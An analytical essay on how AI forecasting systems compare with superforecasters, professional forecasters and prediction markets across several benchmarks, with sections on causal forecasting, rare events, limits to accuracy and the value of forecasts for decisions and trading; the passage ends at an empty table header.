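On the main leaderboard, each market question comes with a market price that is ten days old by the time forecasts are due. GPT-4.5 mostly repeated that price. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. GPT-4.5 was the leading model when the gap stood at 0.020 in October 2025, so that gap was poor evidence of how well a model could forecast such questions without seeing a price.

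Models forecast market questions much better when they are shown the market price. The institute runs its own models on the same questions with and without it, and *The copier line* reports a median score on market questions of 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 0.5, and 68.1 with it. The models would have done better to copy the price exactly, which would have scored 70.9. They had no search tools, and a system that can read the news should lose less when the price is missing. On FABench, which shows models no prices, most models came close to the market once they could search.

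*The copier line* then compared the 527 entries that had enough resolved questions with the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

The correction matters because a test at the usual threshold will wrongly show an edge over the market for about 2.5 percent of entries that have none. On the uncorrected test, 437 entries were clearly worse than the market, leaving 90 that might be as good. Chance alone should make about two of those 90 look better than the market. The two that did were Cassi's entry of May 2026, which beat the market's Brier score by 0.022 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters, who beat it by 0.017 (p = 0.017).

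The analysis argues that the results for the superforecasters and Cassi should be read without the correction, because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That seems right for the superforecasters, since the benchmark was designed from the start to compare models with them. The argument is less convincing for Cassi. The institute named Cassi in July because it topped the leaderboard, and the August analysis must have used largely the same questions, so any luck that helped Cassi reach the top would also have improved its result in the analysis.

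ForecastBench puts models at a disadvantage by comparing their forecasts with the price on the day forecasts are due, which is slightly more accurate than the older price in the prompt (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). About a quarter of the entries on the published leaderboard did better than simply repeating the older price, but without a significance test, many of those results could be due to luck.

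*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about ordinary models, using 25 ForecastBench rounds from 2024 to 2026. It estimated that frontier models add close to no information to a liquid market's price, that this amount has not increased as models have grown, and that superforecasters added at least ten times as much. Vaticinus is a little-known group, and the paper predates Cassi's lead on market questions.

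The Forecasting Research Institute already knew most of this. It had itself reported GPT-4.5's copying, it publishes a separate leaderboard for models that are not given a price, and it warned about overlapping error margins in its July post. *The copier line* acknowledges this and criticizes people who repeat the headline without the caveats.

The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so copying does not make the comparison with humans unfair. One of them wrote that a price of 36 percent seemed about right. Copying alone also cannot explain Cassi's result, because a perfect copy of the latest price would only have matched the market. Cassi makes its own forecast, compares it with the price, and has a model reconsider if the two differ a lot. In an earlier version, this step improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01.

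For someone who can already see a market price, a system's value is what it adds to that price, and so far nearly all systems have added nothing. Most questions that governments and firms care about have no market. The market half of ForecastBench is a poor guide to how the top systems would do on those questions, because nobody outside the teams knows how their systems would perform without a market price.

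The market questions are also easier than they sound. About half have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders consider them nearly settled. Good Judgment complains that others are effectively dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

### The Financial Times test on interest rates

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* compared an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The backtest covered decisions from November 2024 onwards and controlled for what the system could have learned in training. The system did about as well as the market, but no better. Good Judgment's account of the test is the fullest, though hardly neutral. It quotes the system's explanation that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one meeting.

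A forecaster that starts from the market price and rarely departs from it will almost automatically score about the same as the market. Such a tie is therefore weak evidence of skill, though it does show that the system's adjustments didn't make its forecasts less accurate than the price overall.

Good Judgment says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the Fed's rate decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a probability of 100 percent, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90. The Fed did cut, but the superforecasters' advantage in Brier score was tiny. They scored 0, while a forecast of 92 percent would score 0.006 and one of 88 percent would score 0.014. If the Fed had not cut, their forecast would have scored 1, the worst possible. The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the whole test can have covered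 only about 14 decisions, which is too few to rank three strong forecasters.

### FutureEval

Metaculus designed FutureEval to compare current automated forecasters, which it calls bots, with current experts. Each season it writes a few hundred questions for bots and also gives some of those questions to ten Pro Forecasters. It hides the Pros' forecasts so bots can't copy them. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and the comparison with the Pros used 99 of these. Typical questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Unlike ForecastBench, FutureEval includes some questions that ask for a number or a choice among several answers.

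For the main comparison, Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so luck on the shared questions cannot get a bot onto the team. It combines each side's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and compares the two with a head-to-head score, which is the peer score applied to two sides. A negative score means the Pros did better. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bot team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 percent lower than the Pros did, and a score of −1 means about 1 percent lower.

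| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The bots showed no sign of catching up with the Pros in the first four seasons. Metaculus noted that a constant gap of about 15 points was consistent with all four results. It did not compare bots with Pros again until spring 2026, and by then the gap had almost disappeared.

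Newer models are the obvious explanation. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the ten best-placed bot makers who answered its survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model. Scaffolds had probably improved too. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, each with one model, a news search and a standard prompt. One of these won the Q1 2025 season, but none made the top ten in spring 2026.

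*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that the Pros had won again, by 0.26 points a question. The two-sided p-value was 0.935, so a gap of that size would be unremarkable between equally skilled forecasters. The p-value also implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, which I used for the last interval in the table. The summer result is closer to zero than the spring one but less precise. It is consistent with a modest lead for either side, but not with anything like the 20-point deficit of 2025.

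The average was near zero even though the Pros did better on 64 percent of the questions in spring, because when the bots won, they often won by more. The bots were slightly behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0), and ahead on numeric ones (+3.5). Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from these figures, since there were only nine multiple-choice questions and 21 numeric ones.

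Individually, the Pros are still ahead. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Playing alone, the best bot in spring scored −4.5 against the Pro team, and adding even one other good bot improved the score. But combining too many lowers it. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about as bad as the top bots in 2024. Anyone who wants forecasts as good as the Pros' therefore needs track records to know which bots to trust.

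The spring rankings also allow a rough check on ForecastBench. Cassi, which matched the superforecasters' median on ForecastBench, finished below all ten Pros. The gap to the lowest-ranked Pro was small, with averages of 17.4 and 18.6 points, and could easily be luck. The Cassi entry that matched the median also dates from May, after the spring season, and may have been a better system. Even so, a median of several superforecasters should be harder to match than a single Pro, so the spring result is a reason to take Good Judgment's worry about the old baseline seriously.

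Good Judgment said in July that the Pros had led every season "by a large margin", which is right for 2024 and 2025 but not for 2026. But its point about teamwork also applies here. Metaculus creates the Pro "team" in its analysis by combining ten separate forecasts, and ten Pros who pooled their evidence and argued might well beat that combination.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a public contest with weekly questions and $5,000 in prizes, open to both people and bots. In June 2025 the best bot, which Metaculus had built on OpenAI's o1, came 25th. The next season a bot from the startup Mantic came eighth out of 549, according to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). Mantic came fourth in the autumn.

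de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, takes up the story from there. A bot from Preseen, a company he works with, came third in spring 2026. On 20 August, with the summer season still running, bots held five of the top ten places. One called laertes was in first place with 661 points, and the best human had 621. That is an interim ranking, and late questions could have changed the order, so it does not establish that a bot won the season. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus (2026), and has no result yet.

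Placings like "eighth out of 549" are less impressive than they sound, because most entrants answer only a few questions. In spring 2026 one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3 percent. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group. Most entrants are also amateurs, although some very good forecasters take part.

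A season has only 50 or 60 questions, which is too few to identify the best forecaster. In FutureEval's individual rankings for spring, which use a similar score, the top Pro averaged 25.3 points a question over 99 questions, with a 95 percent interval from 18.9 to 31.7. The tenth-place forecaster, a bot, averaged 20.5, which is inside that interval, so a different set of questions could easily have reshuffled the top ten. With 55 questions the interval would be about a third wider, because margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of questions.

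The trend is better evidence than any single placing. The best bots in these reports rose from 25th to eighth, fourth and third in successive seasons, and then led the field in late August. Luck alone is unlikely to produce such a steady climb. Part of the climb may reflect more bots taking part, since the luckiest of twenty bots will usually finish higher than the luckiest of five.

De Neufville, who had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans, now thinks they are close. He compares the Cup results to exhibition matches and attributes the bots' success to how much research they can do. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's electoral board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters to learn the Pope's travel plans. A person could do either, but he estimates that a model can do in half an hour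 research that would take him a week.

### Parity so far

ForecastBench has thousands of questions, but its human scores are two years old. FutureEval has recent human scores, but only about a hundred shared questions in a season, and the Cup has even fewer. Since the contests have different weaknesses, no single flaw is likely to explain why all three moved in the same direction. Together they are good evidence that the best forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters working separately, at least on public questions that resolve within a few months. ForecastBench also asks about events up to ten years away, but most of its questions that have resolved so far were short-range.

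The superforecasters' median still narrowly leads ForecastBench, the Pro team has won every season of FutureEval, and four Pros finished above every bot in the latest season. Alexander's claim that models "equal or beat" human forecasters is right about "equal", but "beat" is premature.

A small lead would take a long time to confirm. If scores vary from question to question as much as they did in spring 2026, a bot team with a true advantage of two points would need about 650 shared questions to have an 80 percent chance of showing it. FutureEval now runs three seasons a year, so at 100 shared questions a season that would take about two years, during which the bots would have changed several times.

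## Where model forecasts are weak and how far accuracy can rise

Nearly all the questions behind these results are about whether something will happen within the next few months. A government considering sanctions needs to know what will follow if it imposes them, perhaps over ten years, and may worry most about an outcome with a 1 percent chance. Tournaments seldom score forecasts like these, so a model that matches superforecasters on ordinary questions may still do badly on them.

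### Conditional and causal questions

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as the probability that the stock market crashes if the Democrats win the next election. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions around the end of 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. He gives no figures but says the models seemed to misunderstand the concept. The researchers he spoke to think models are still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions but expect gradual improvement.

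Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who has to make a choice. Suppose a voter in 2025 wants to know whether electing Democrats in 2026 would harm the economy, and asks how likely a bad economy is in 2027 if they win. A bad economy in 2026 would help the opposition win and might also last into 2027. To put invented numbers on Alexander's example, let the economy in 2026 be bad with probability 0.5. The Democrats win with probability 0.8 if it is bad and 0.4 if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy stays bad with probability 0.7 and a good one turns bad with probability 0.2. Then

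P(bad in 2027 | Democrats win) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.53.

The same calculation for a Democratic defeat gives about 0.33. The gap is 20 points even though the example assumes that the election has no effect. A causal forecast estimates the probability if someone could set the winner and change nothing else. Here that probability is 0.45 for either party.

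Real models produce gaps like this. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, describes asking Claude Opus 5 about a legislative pause on training frontier AI models in the United States. The model put the chance of an AI disaster costing over $1 billion at 62 percent if the pause passed and 8 percent if it did not. It gave the pause only a 1.5 percent chance of passing, and reasoned that Congress would probably act only after some great shock. The higher figure therefore did not mean that a pause would cause disasters. These estimates are sensible as conditional forecasts, but a legislator who took them as advice would wrongly vote against the pause.

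FutureSearch's remedy is a prompt that asks the model to imagine advising someone who is about to make a decision. The company limits the prompt to cases such as grants, where a single decision-maker will act soon and can't easily reverse the decision. Its evidence that the prompt works is weak, because it is only that the model's reasoning looks right, and the prompt did not fix the legislation example.

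Another approach, which researchers suggested to Alexander, is to condition on more variables. In the election example, holding the 2026 economy fixed is enough, because the winner then makes no difference. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but manageable for a model. But the method depends on choosing the right variables. Leaving out a common cause keeps the bias, and holding fixed something that the election changes, such as tax policy, would hide a real effect. Alexander reports that at least one company does something similar, and that no one has studied how well it works.

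### Replaying a simulated world

History happens only once, so nobody can check a causal forecast against what would have happened otherwise. In 2017 IARPA proposed scoring such forecasts in a simulated world that researchers could rerun. The Forecasting Research Institute has now scored language models this way using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization* in which computer-controlled civilisations compete for territory and technology.

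In a June pilot reported in *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) paused games at turn 60 and gave models a written report on the state of the world. They then copied the saved game, changed one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a civilisation's treasury, and continued playing the copy. The original and the copy have the same past, so a shock like the one in the legislation example cannot explain a difference between them.

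Luck can still affect a forecaster's score if each copy of a game runs only once. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a larger study in November under the same title, replayed each saved game 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event occurs closely estimates its true probability q. A forecast f scores (f − q)², which measures the forecaster's error without the luck of the outcome.

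For the conditional questions, Lee and colleagues told 24 models one fact about what happened after turn 60 and had them revise an earlier forecast. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five points, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 percent of the time, so they seem to have grasped the concept. But they misjudged how large the change should be, and on average the revised forecasts were no better than the originals.

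Most of the error came from the models being bad at forecasting Freeciv games, not from the condition. Their revised forecasts had an average squared error of 0.119, while a forecaster who knew the true unconditional probability and ignored the new fact would have scored 0.015. On ordinary questions with probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, none of the models did better than the average from other games. They also ran at their lowest reasoning settings and were given only the report, whereas the replays started from the full state of the game. The best forecasting systems might do much better.

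The November study used Starsim, a disease simulator, to test causal questions. Models forecast infections among 5,000 simulated people if some share of them were vaccinated on day 21. All 23 models in the comparison beat a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine. Their average error was about 0.7 on a normalised scale, and the simple forecast's was 2.86. This was an easy test, because it is common knowledge that vaccines reduce infections. Without the vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used nothing beyond the report.

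The conditional questions were about one simulator and the causal questions were about another, so the results can't show whether models distinguish the two kinds. Confusing the two makes the 62 percent figure dangerous. Researchers could use Freeciv to test directly whether models distinguish them, by giving models the conditional and causal versions of the same question in cases where the answers differ.

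### Rare and distant events

Too few rare events occur to score forecasts of them reliably. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1 percent, one forecaster reports 1 percent and another reports 3 percent. The second overstates the risk threefold, but the expected difference in their Brier scores is only 0.02², or 0.0004. The difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.004, ten times as much. An 80 percent chance of detecting the better forecaster would require nearly 800 independent questions, about eight of which would resolve "yes". If the true probability were 0.1 percent and the second forecaster reported 0.3 percent, it would require nearly 8,000. There will not be that many independent questions about wars between major powers or new pandemics.

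Forecasts of distant events also take years to check. In July 2026 Alexander asked two commercial AI forecasters for the probability that the US rate of colds would halve by 2040. They gave 7 and 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could be making the same mistake from the same evidence, and nobody can check until 2040.

Simulation helps here too, because researchers can generate as many rare events as they like. Lee and colleagues ran 15 cities in Micropolis, the open-source version of *SimCity*, and asked models about disasters and other changes over the next three to ten game years. For 940 questions, the true probability was 5 percent or less, with an average of 1.5 percent. Every model's average forecast on these questions was too high, ranging from 5 to 30 percent, though more capable models overestimated less.

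Some of this overestimation is unavoidable, because the researchers picked the questions by their true probabilities, and a forecaster who can't tell a 1 percent risk from a 10 percent one should answer somewhere in between. The average for the same question in other cities is a fairer comparison, and 16 of the 24 models beat it. So the models could pick out some of the safer cases, but their probabilities were too high for disaster planning.

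At long horizons the models made the opposite mistake and underestimated growth. Outcomes should exceed a well-calibrated 75th percentile at most a quarter of the time. In Freeciv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues then gave 28 models historical data on measles in American states between 1928 and 1962, and outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the 75th percentile 82 percent of the time. The measles result matters more because it comes from real epidemics.

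### AI progress

Forecasters have also underestimated progress in AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Some of the forecasts came from a panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

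| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
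| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd gave it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem that year at 5 percent. That September, OpenAI published a solution to the one on the Navier–Stokes equations.

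A 5 percent forecast for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.90, but events given a 5 percent chance should happen one time in twenty, so one miss proves little. The whole list of misses is stronger evidence, but not as strong as its length suggests, because AI progress sped up in 2024 and anyone who expected it to slow down again would have been too low on most of these questions. The list also consists mainly of human forecasts, so the evidence against AI forecasters on this subject is mostly the 5 percent forecast and Alexander's remark that AI forecasters have been too low every year.

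Todd traces his forecasting errors to two habits. He split the difference between the old trend and the faster one, and he thought of benchmark scores in percentage points, even though a rise from 2 to 4 percent can take as much progress as one from 10 to 20. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both. Models can make the same mistakes, and could presumably learn to avoid them too.

Forecasters have been right about some aspects of AI. Most expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, which Todd counts as correct. Superforecasters can also outperform subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters were more accurate than biosecurity and virology experts at predicting the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. Forecasters'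 worst errors have been about how fast AI capabilities grow, which is what a government planning for AI most needs to know.

### Are the best humans already near the limit?

All these weaknesses might shrink as models improve. On ordinary geopolitical questions, however, there may be little left to gain. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their argument has three premises:

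1. AI greatly outperforms people only at tasks where human limitations matter a lot, as speed does in chess, and few real-world tasks are like that.
2. Geopolitical events such as elections have a high irreducible error, meaning error that remains however good the forecaster is, because chance plays a large part.
3. Trained humans are already close to that limit.

They conclude that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting such events. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

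Most people would agree that chance matters a lot in geopolitics, but AI could still pull ahead if people are well short of the limit chance imposes. The conclusion depends on trained humans being close to that limit, which the essay supports with a judgment rather than a measurement.

Earlier research on social outcomes gives the judgment some support. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children at age 15, including school grades and eviction, from thousands of variables covering birth to age nine. The best models were only slightly more accurate than a simple one with four variables. However, every team used data from the same survey, so the result may show the limits of that survey rather than of prediction in general.

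Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, draws a similar lesson from sport and film in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. In 2010, he and his co-authors found that prediction markets barely beat simple statistical models at forecasting American football, baseball and box-office takings. He thinks most things people want to predict are about as chaotic as next month's weather, and expects AI to become only slightly better than humans at forecasting.

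Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that he leans "about 70-30" towards AI forecasting far better than the best humans. He points out that leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep matches uncertain, so sport is a poor guide to geopolitics. Markets in the sports data beat a constant forecast of 0.5 by about 0.04 in Brier score, while the Pros on Metaculus beat it by about 0.13. Reeves and his co-authors had already addressed part of this objection by looking only at lopsided games, where the market's error was still only about 4 percent smaller than that of a model based on win–loss records.

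The comparison with Metaculus shows that geopolitical questions are easier to predict than football, but not how much more accurate forecasts could become. An improvement of 0.13 leaves the Pros with a score of about 0.12, and the best achievable score could be anywhere between that and zero.

Other evidence shows that typical forecasters fall short of the limit on accuracy, and typical markets probably do too. Teams beat individuals in the Good Judgment Project, and blending the AIA Forecaster's forecasts with market prices was more accurate than using either alone. Superforecasters also did slightly better than the market price on ForecastBench, though *The copier line* found that the lead was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. These results are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is mainly about teams, because none of them shows how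 far the best teams are from the limit.

The limit also depends on what the forecaster knows. An election that is close to a coin toss for someone who has read only the headlines may be much less uncertain for someone who has read every local poll. Narayanan and Kapoor regard speed as irrelevant to most tasks. This seems to be the weakest part of their argument, because questions have deadlines, and a system that does a week's reading in half an hour can know more by the deadline than a person can. However, teams with good software can also read faster, and some decisive facts, such as a leader's private intentions, may not be available to outsiders.

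### What the next two years could show

Alexander uses analogies to estimate the ceiling on AI forecasting accuracy. On the scale used, which is derived from Metaculus, professional forecasters score about 35, the best human team scores 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster would score 100. If AI improves on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models in Reeves's study, the ceiling is 56. If it improves on them by as much as Samotsvety, a celebrated forecasting team, improved on ordinary superforecasters, the ceiling is 65. An analogy with chess, where programs now beat the best humans even after giving up more than two pawns, puts the ceiling at 85.

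Alexander translates these into the average probability an AI would give to events that do happen when the market is at 50 percent. The three values are 54, 56 and 62 percent. If the AI is calibrated and its forecasts on such questions average 0.5 with variance v, its average forecast for the events that happen is 0.5 + 2v and its expected Brier score is 0.25 − v. The three ceilings therefore correspond to scores of about 0.23, 0.22 and 0.19, where the market gets 0.25. Even the highest ceiling would leave most of the uncertainty. Alexander admits that the scale involves rough arithmetic, and the analogies don't measure how predictable the world is.

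In July 2026 Alexander put the best systems at about 31 on this scale, improving by 0.9 points a month. If that continued, they would reach about 42 in July 2027, within the range of the best human team, and about 53 a year later, above it. Narayanan and Kapoor name no score, but their argument implies that scores should level off around those of the best teams. Reeves would expect them to level off slightly higher. Alexander expects a fairly clear answer within a year and a decisive one within two. It is too early to see any flattening in FutureEval, where the change in the bots' score between spring and summer 2026 was well within chance (p = 0.784).

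Alexander also treats forecasting as a test of whether AI can far exceed humans at other messy skills, such as persuasion and research. Reeves rejects that inference. He expects AI to become far better than people at most things, but compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game at which nobody can be superhuman because it involves no skill.

*AI and Its Consequences*, a list of dated predictions, includes a question on whether AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. "Meaningfully outperform" has no agreed threshold, so a result in the low 40s would be open to dispute. In FutureEval's summer season, the best bot finished above six of the ten Pros, but it was also the luckiest of a large field, and the bot team did not beat the Pro team. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is harder to test because it concerns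 teams with simple tools. FutureEval combines the forecasts of Pros who work separately, so even a clear win for the bots there would not refute it.

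## What a more accurate forecast is worth in decisions and markets

A forecast has practical value only when it changes what somebody does. Suppose a firm can pay C to protect itself against an event that would otherwise cost it L. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so protection is worth buying when p exceeds C/L. A firm that can spend $200,000 to avoid a $1 million loss should do so if the loss is more than 20 percent likely.

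Now suppose the firm acts on a forecast r that differs from p. The error does harm only when the threshold t = C/L lies between r and p, because otherwise the firm makes the same choice as it would have made with the right probability. When t does lie between them, the mistake costs the difference between pL and C, which is |p − t|L. If the thresholds of many decisions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average cost of the error is

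L × (area under |t − p| between p and r) = L(r − p)²/2.

The term (r − p)² is the avoidable part of the expected Brier score, so a forecasting error costs half the avoidable Brier error times L. When two forecasters answer the same questions, their unavoidable error is the same and cancels out of the difference between their scores. Lowering the Brier score by 0.01 is therefore worth 0.005L, or $5,000 per decision when L is $1 million.

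When $1 million is at stake, the gap of 0.041 on ForecastBench between the public's median answer and the best specialised AI is worth about $20,000. The gap between the best AI and the superforecasters is worth about $300, so a firm that already has an expert panel would gain almost no accuracy by switching to the AI.

The value of a better forecast in a single decision can be zero or far above the average. If the true probability is 30 percent, the firm with the 20 percent threshold gains nothing by improving its forecast from 25 to 30 percent, because it buys the protection either way. Improving the forecast from 15 to 30 percent saves the firm $100,000, about nine times what the formula gives for an error of that size.

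Real thresholds are also unevenly spread. Protection against disasters often costs a small fraction of the possible loss, so those thresholds cluster near zero. In that range, models' forecasts for Lee and colleagues' simulated cities were too high. If protection costs $30,000 and the possible loss is $1 million, a firm that believes a forecast of 5 percent when the true risk is 1.5 percent spends $30,000 to avoid an expected loss of $15,000. Under the formula, that error would cost only about $600.

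### The growth-optimal stake

A bettor chooses how much to stake as well as whether to bet, so even a small improvement in a forecast can change the decision. Suppose a contract that pays $1 costs 50 cents, and the bettor correctly believes it has a 55 percent chance of paying. Staking everything on each bet leads to ruin at the first loss, while staking very little earns little. In 1956 John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out the stake that makes capital grow fastest in the long run. If the bettor believes the contract will pay with probability p, and it costs q dollars, the stake is the fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) of the bettor's capital, which here is 10 percent.

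A win then multiplies the capital by 1.10 and a loss multiplies it by 0.90. The average logarithmic growth per bet is

0.55 × ln 1.10 + 0.45 × ln 0.90 ≈ 0.005,

or about 0.5 percent. Over 500 independent bets this compounds to e^2.5, roughly twelvefold. That is the typical result, and luck still matters a lot: the bettor has about a 13 percent chance of finishing with less than the starting capital.

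When a bettor stakes the fraction of capital that Kelly's formula recommends, the capital's growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of the edge, the difference between the true probability and the price. If a contract is priced at 50 percent and the true probability is 55 percent, the formula recommends staking 10 percent. With half that edge and half that stake, 500 bets typically almost double the money. Overestimating the edge does more harm than having a smaller one. If the true probability is 52.5 percent and the bettor still stakes 10 percent, the growth disappears. If it is 51 percent, the bettor typically loses almost 80 percent of the capital over 500 bets. Many traders therefore stake a quarter of the Kelly fraction, which would still typically triple their money over 500 bets if the true probability were 55 percent.

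### Costs, thin markets and better-informed traders

Trading costs subtract directly from the edge. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between the buying and selling prices on prediction markets is often two to five cents. If the gap is four cents and centered on 50 cents, a buyer pays 52. A fee of one cent a share raises the cost to 53 and cuts the edge from five cents to two. Even with the best stake, 500 bets would then multiply the capital by about 1.5 instead of 12.

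The amount anyone can bet at a good price is also limited. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes a February 2026 simulation on Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. The company forecast 153 markets and found 24 where its forecast differed enough from the price to bet on. It then simulated spreading $100,000 equally across them, using real traders' open orders. Only eight positions filled completely, and half the money could not be spent at an acceptable price. The largest disagreement was over whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 times that month. The system's forecast was 45 percent and the market price implied 6 percent, but only $60 of that position could be filled.

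The twelvefold figure also depends on the bets being independent. Someone who stakes 10 percent of their money on each of ten contracts that all depend on one election has staked all their money on that election. In the simulation, four of the 24 positions, with nearly a third of the money, were bets on Jasmine Crockett over James Talarico in the Texas Senate primary.

A forecast may differ from the market price because other traders know something the forecaster doesn't. For this reason, FutureSearch skips sports, cryptocurrency and markets prone to insider trading. *TimeSeek* (2026), an offline comparison of models with market prices, suggests that a model's disagreement with the market is most useful when traders are unsure. When a Claude model differed from the market by more than 20 percentage points, it was on the right side 81 percent of the time if the price was near 50 percent (68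 cases), but only 20 percent of the time if traders were close to certain (81 cases).

### Founders' claims

The people who report the largest profits build or sell forecasting systems. One founder told Alexander his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25 percent with a portfolio hedged against the market's overall movements. Alexander believes them both, but he offers no trading records that outsiders could check.

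The first claim is arithmetically possible. If each bet returns 0.5 percent, a gain of that size takes about 2,200 successive bets, or ten a day for seven months. But winners are more likely to attend a prediction-market conference, and people who lost their $35 have less reason to mention it.

When Alexander asked whether he could do it again, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken the limited easy money on Kalshi and people with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest. Larger stakes are also harder to place. A 10% stake is $3.50 for a trader with $35, which almost any market can absorb, but $200,000 for a trader with $2 million. FutureSearch's simulation could not fully place even $4,167 in 16 of its 24 markets.

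### Backtests and replays

Backtests can cover far more bets, but *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) points out that many studies of AI traders assume every order fills completely at the closing price. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) used real buying and selling prices but also assumed that trades do not move the price. One of its authors works for Kalshi's research arm.

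Their paper explains how accuracy turns into profit. Suppose a trader with forecast p buys 2(p − q) shares at price q, or bets on "no" if this is negative. If the outcome y is 1 or 0, the profit before costs is

2(p − q)(y − q) = [(q − y)² − (p − y)²] + (p − q)².

The bracket is the forecast's Brier advantage over the price, and the last term is the squared disagreement between them, which is never negative. A forecaster can therefore make money without being more accurate than the market. For example, if the true probability is 52.5 percent, a price of 50 cents and a forecast of 55 percent are equally wrong, but a trader who buys at that price gains 2.5 cents a share on average before trading costs. Costs of three cents a share would turn that gain into a loss.

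Gu and colleagues applied this rule to 94,453 forecasts by 18 models. Most of the models lost money, but the best versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were slightly more accurate than the market, returned 27 to 39 percent on the money staked.

A forecast that is more accurate than the market's can also lose money under a bad staking rule. In one of the paper's examples, three candidates have true chances of 10, 10 and 80 percent. The market gives them 80, 10 and 10, and the forecaster gives them 64, 32 and 4, which is also badly wrong but slightly closer to the truth. Kelly's rule stakes money as if the forecast were true and loses 28 percent of the capital on average, mostly on the first candidate. Under the rule above, the forecaster bets against the first candidate and makes a profit.

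*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested staking rules on forecasts that the paper's agent had made while trading on Polymarket. Every rule used the same forecasts and prices.

| Trading rule | Trades | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|
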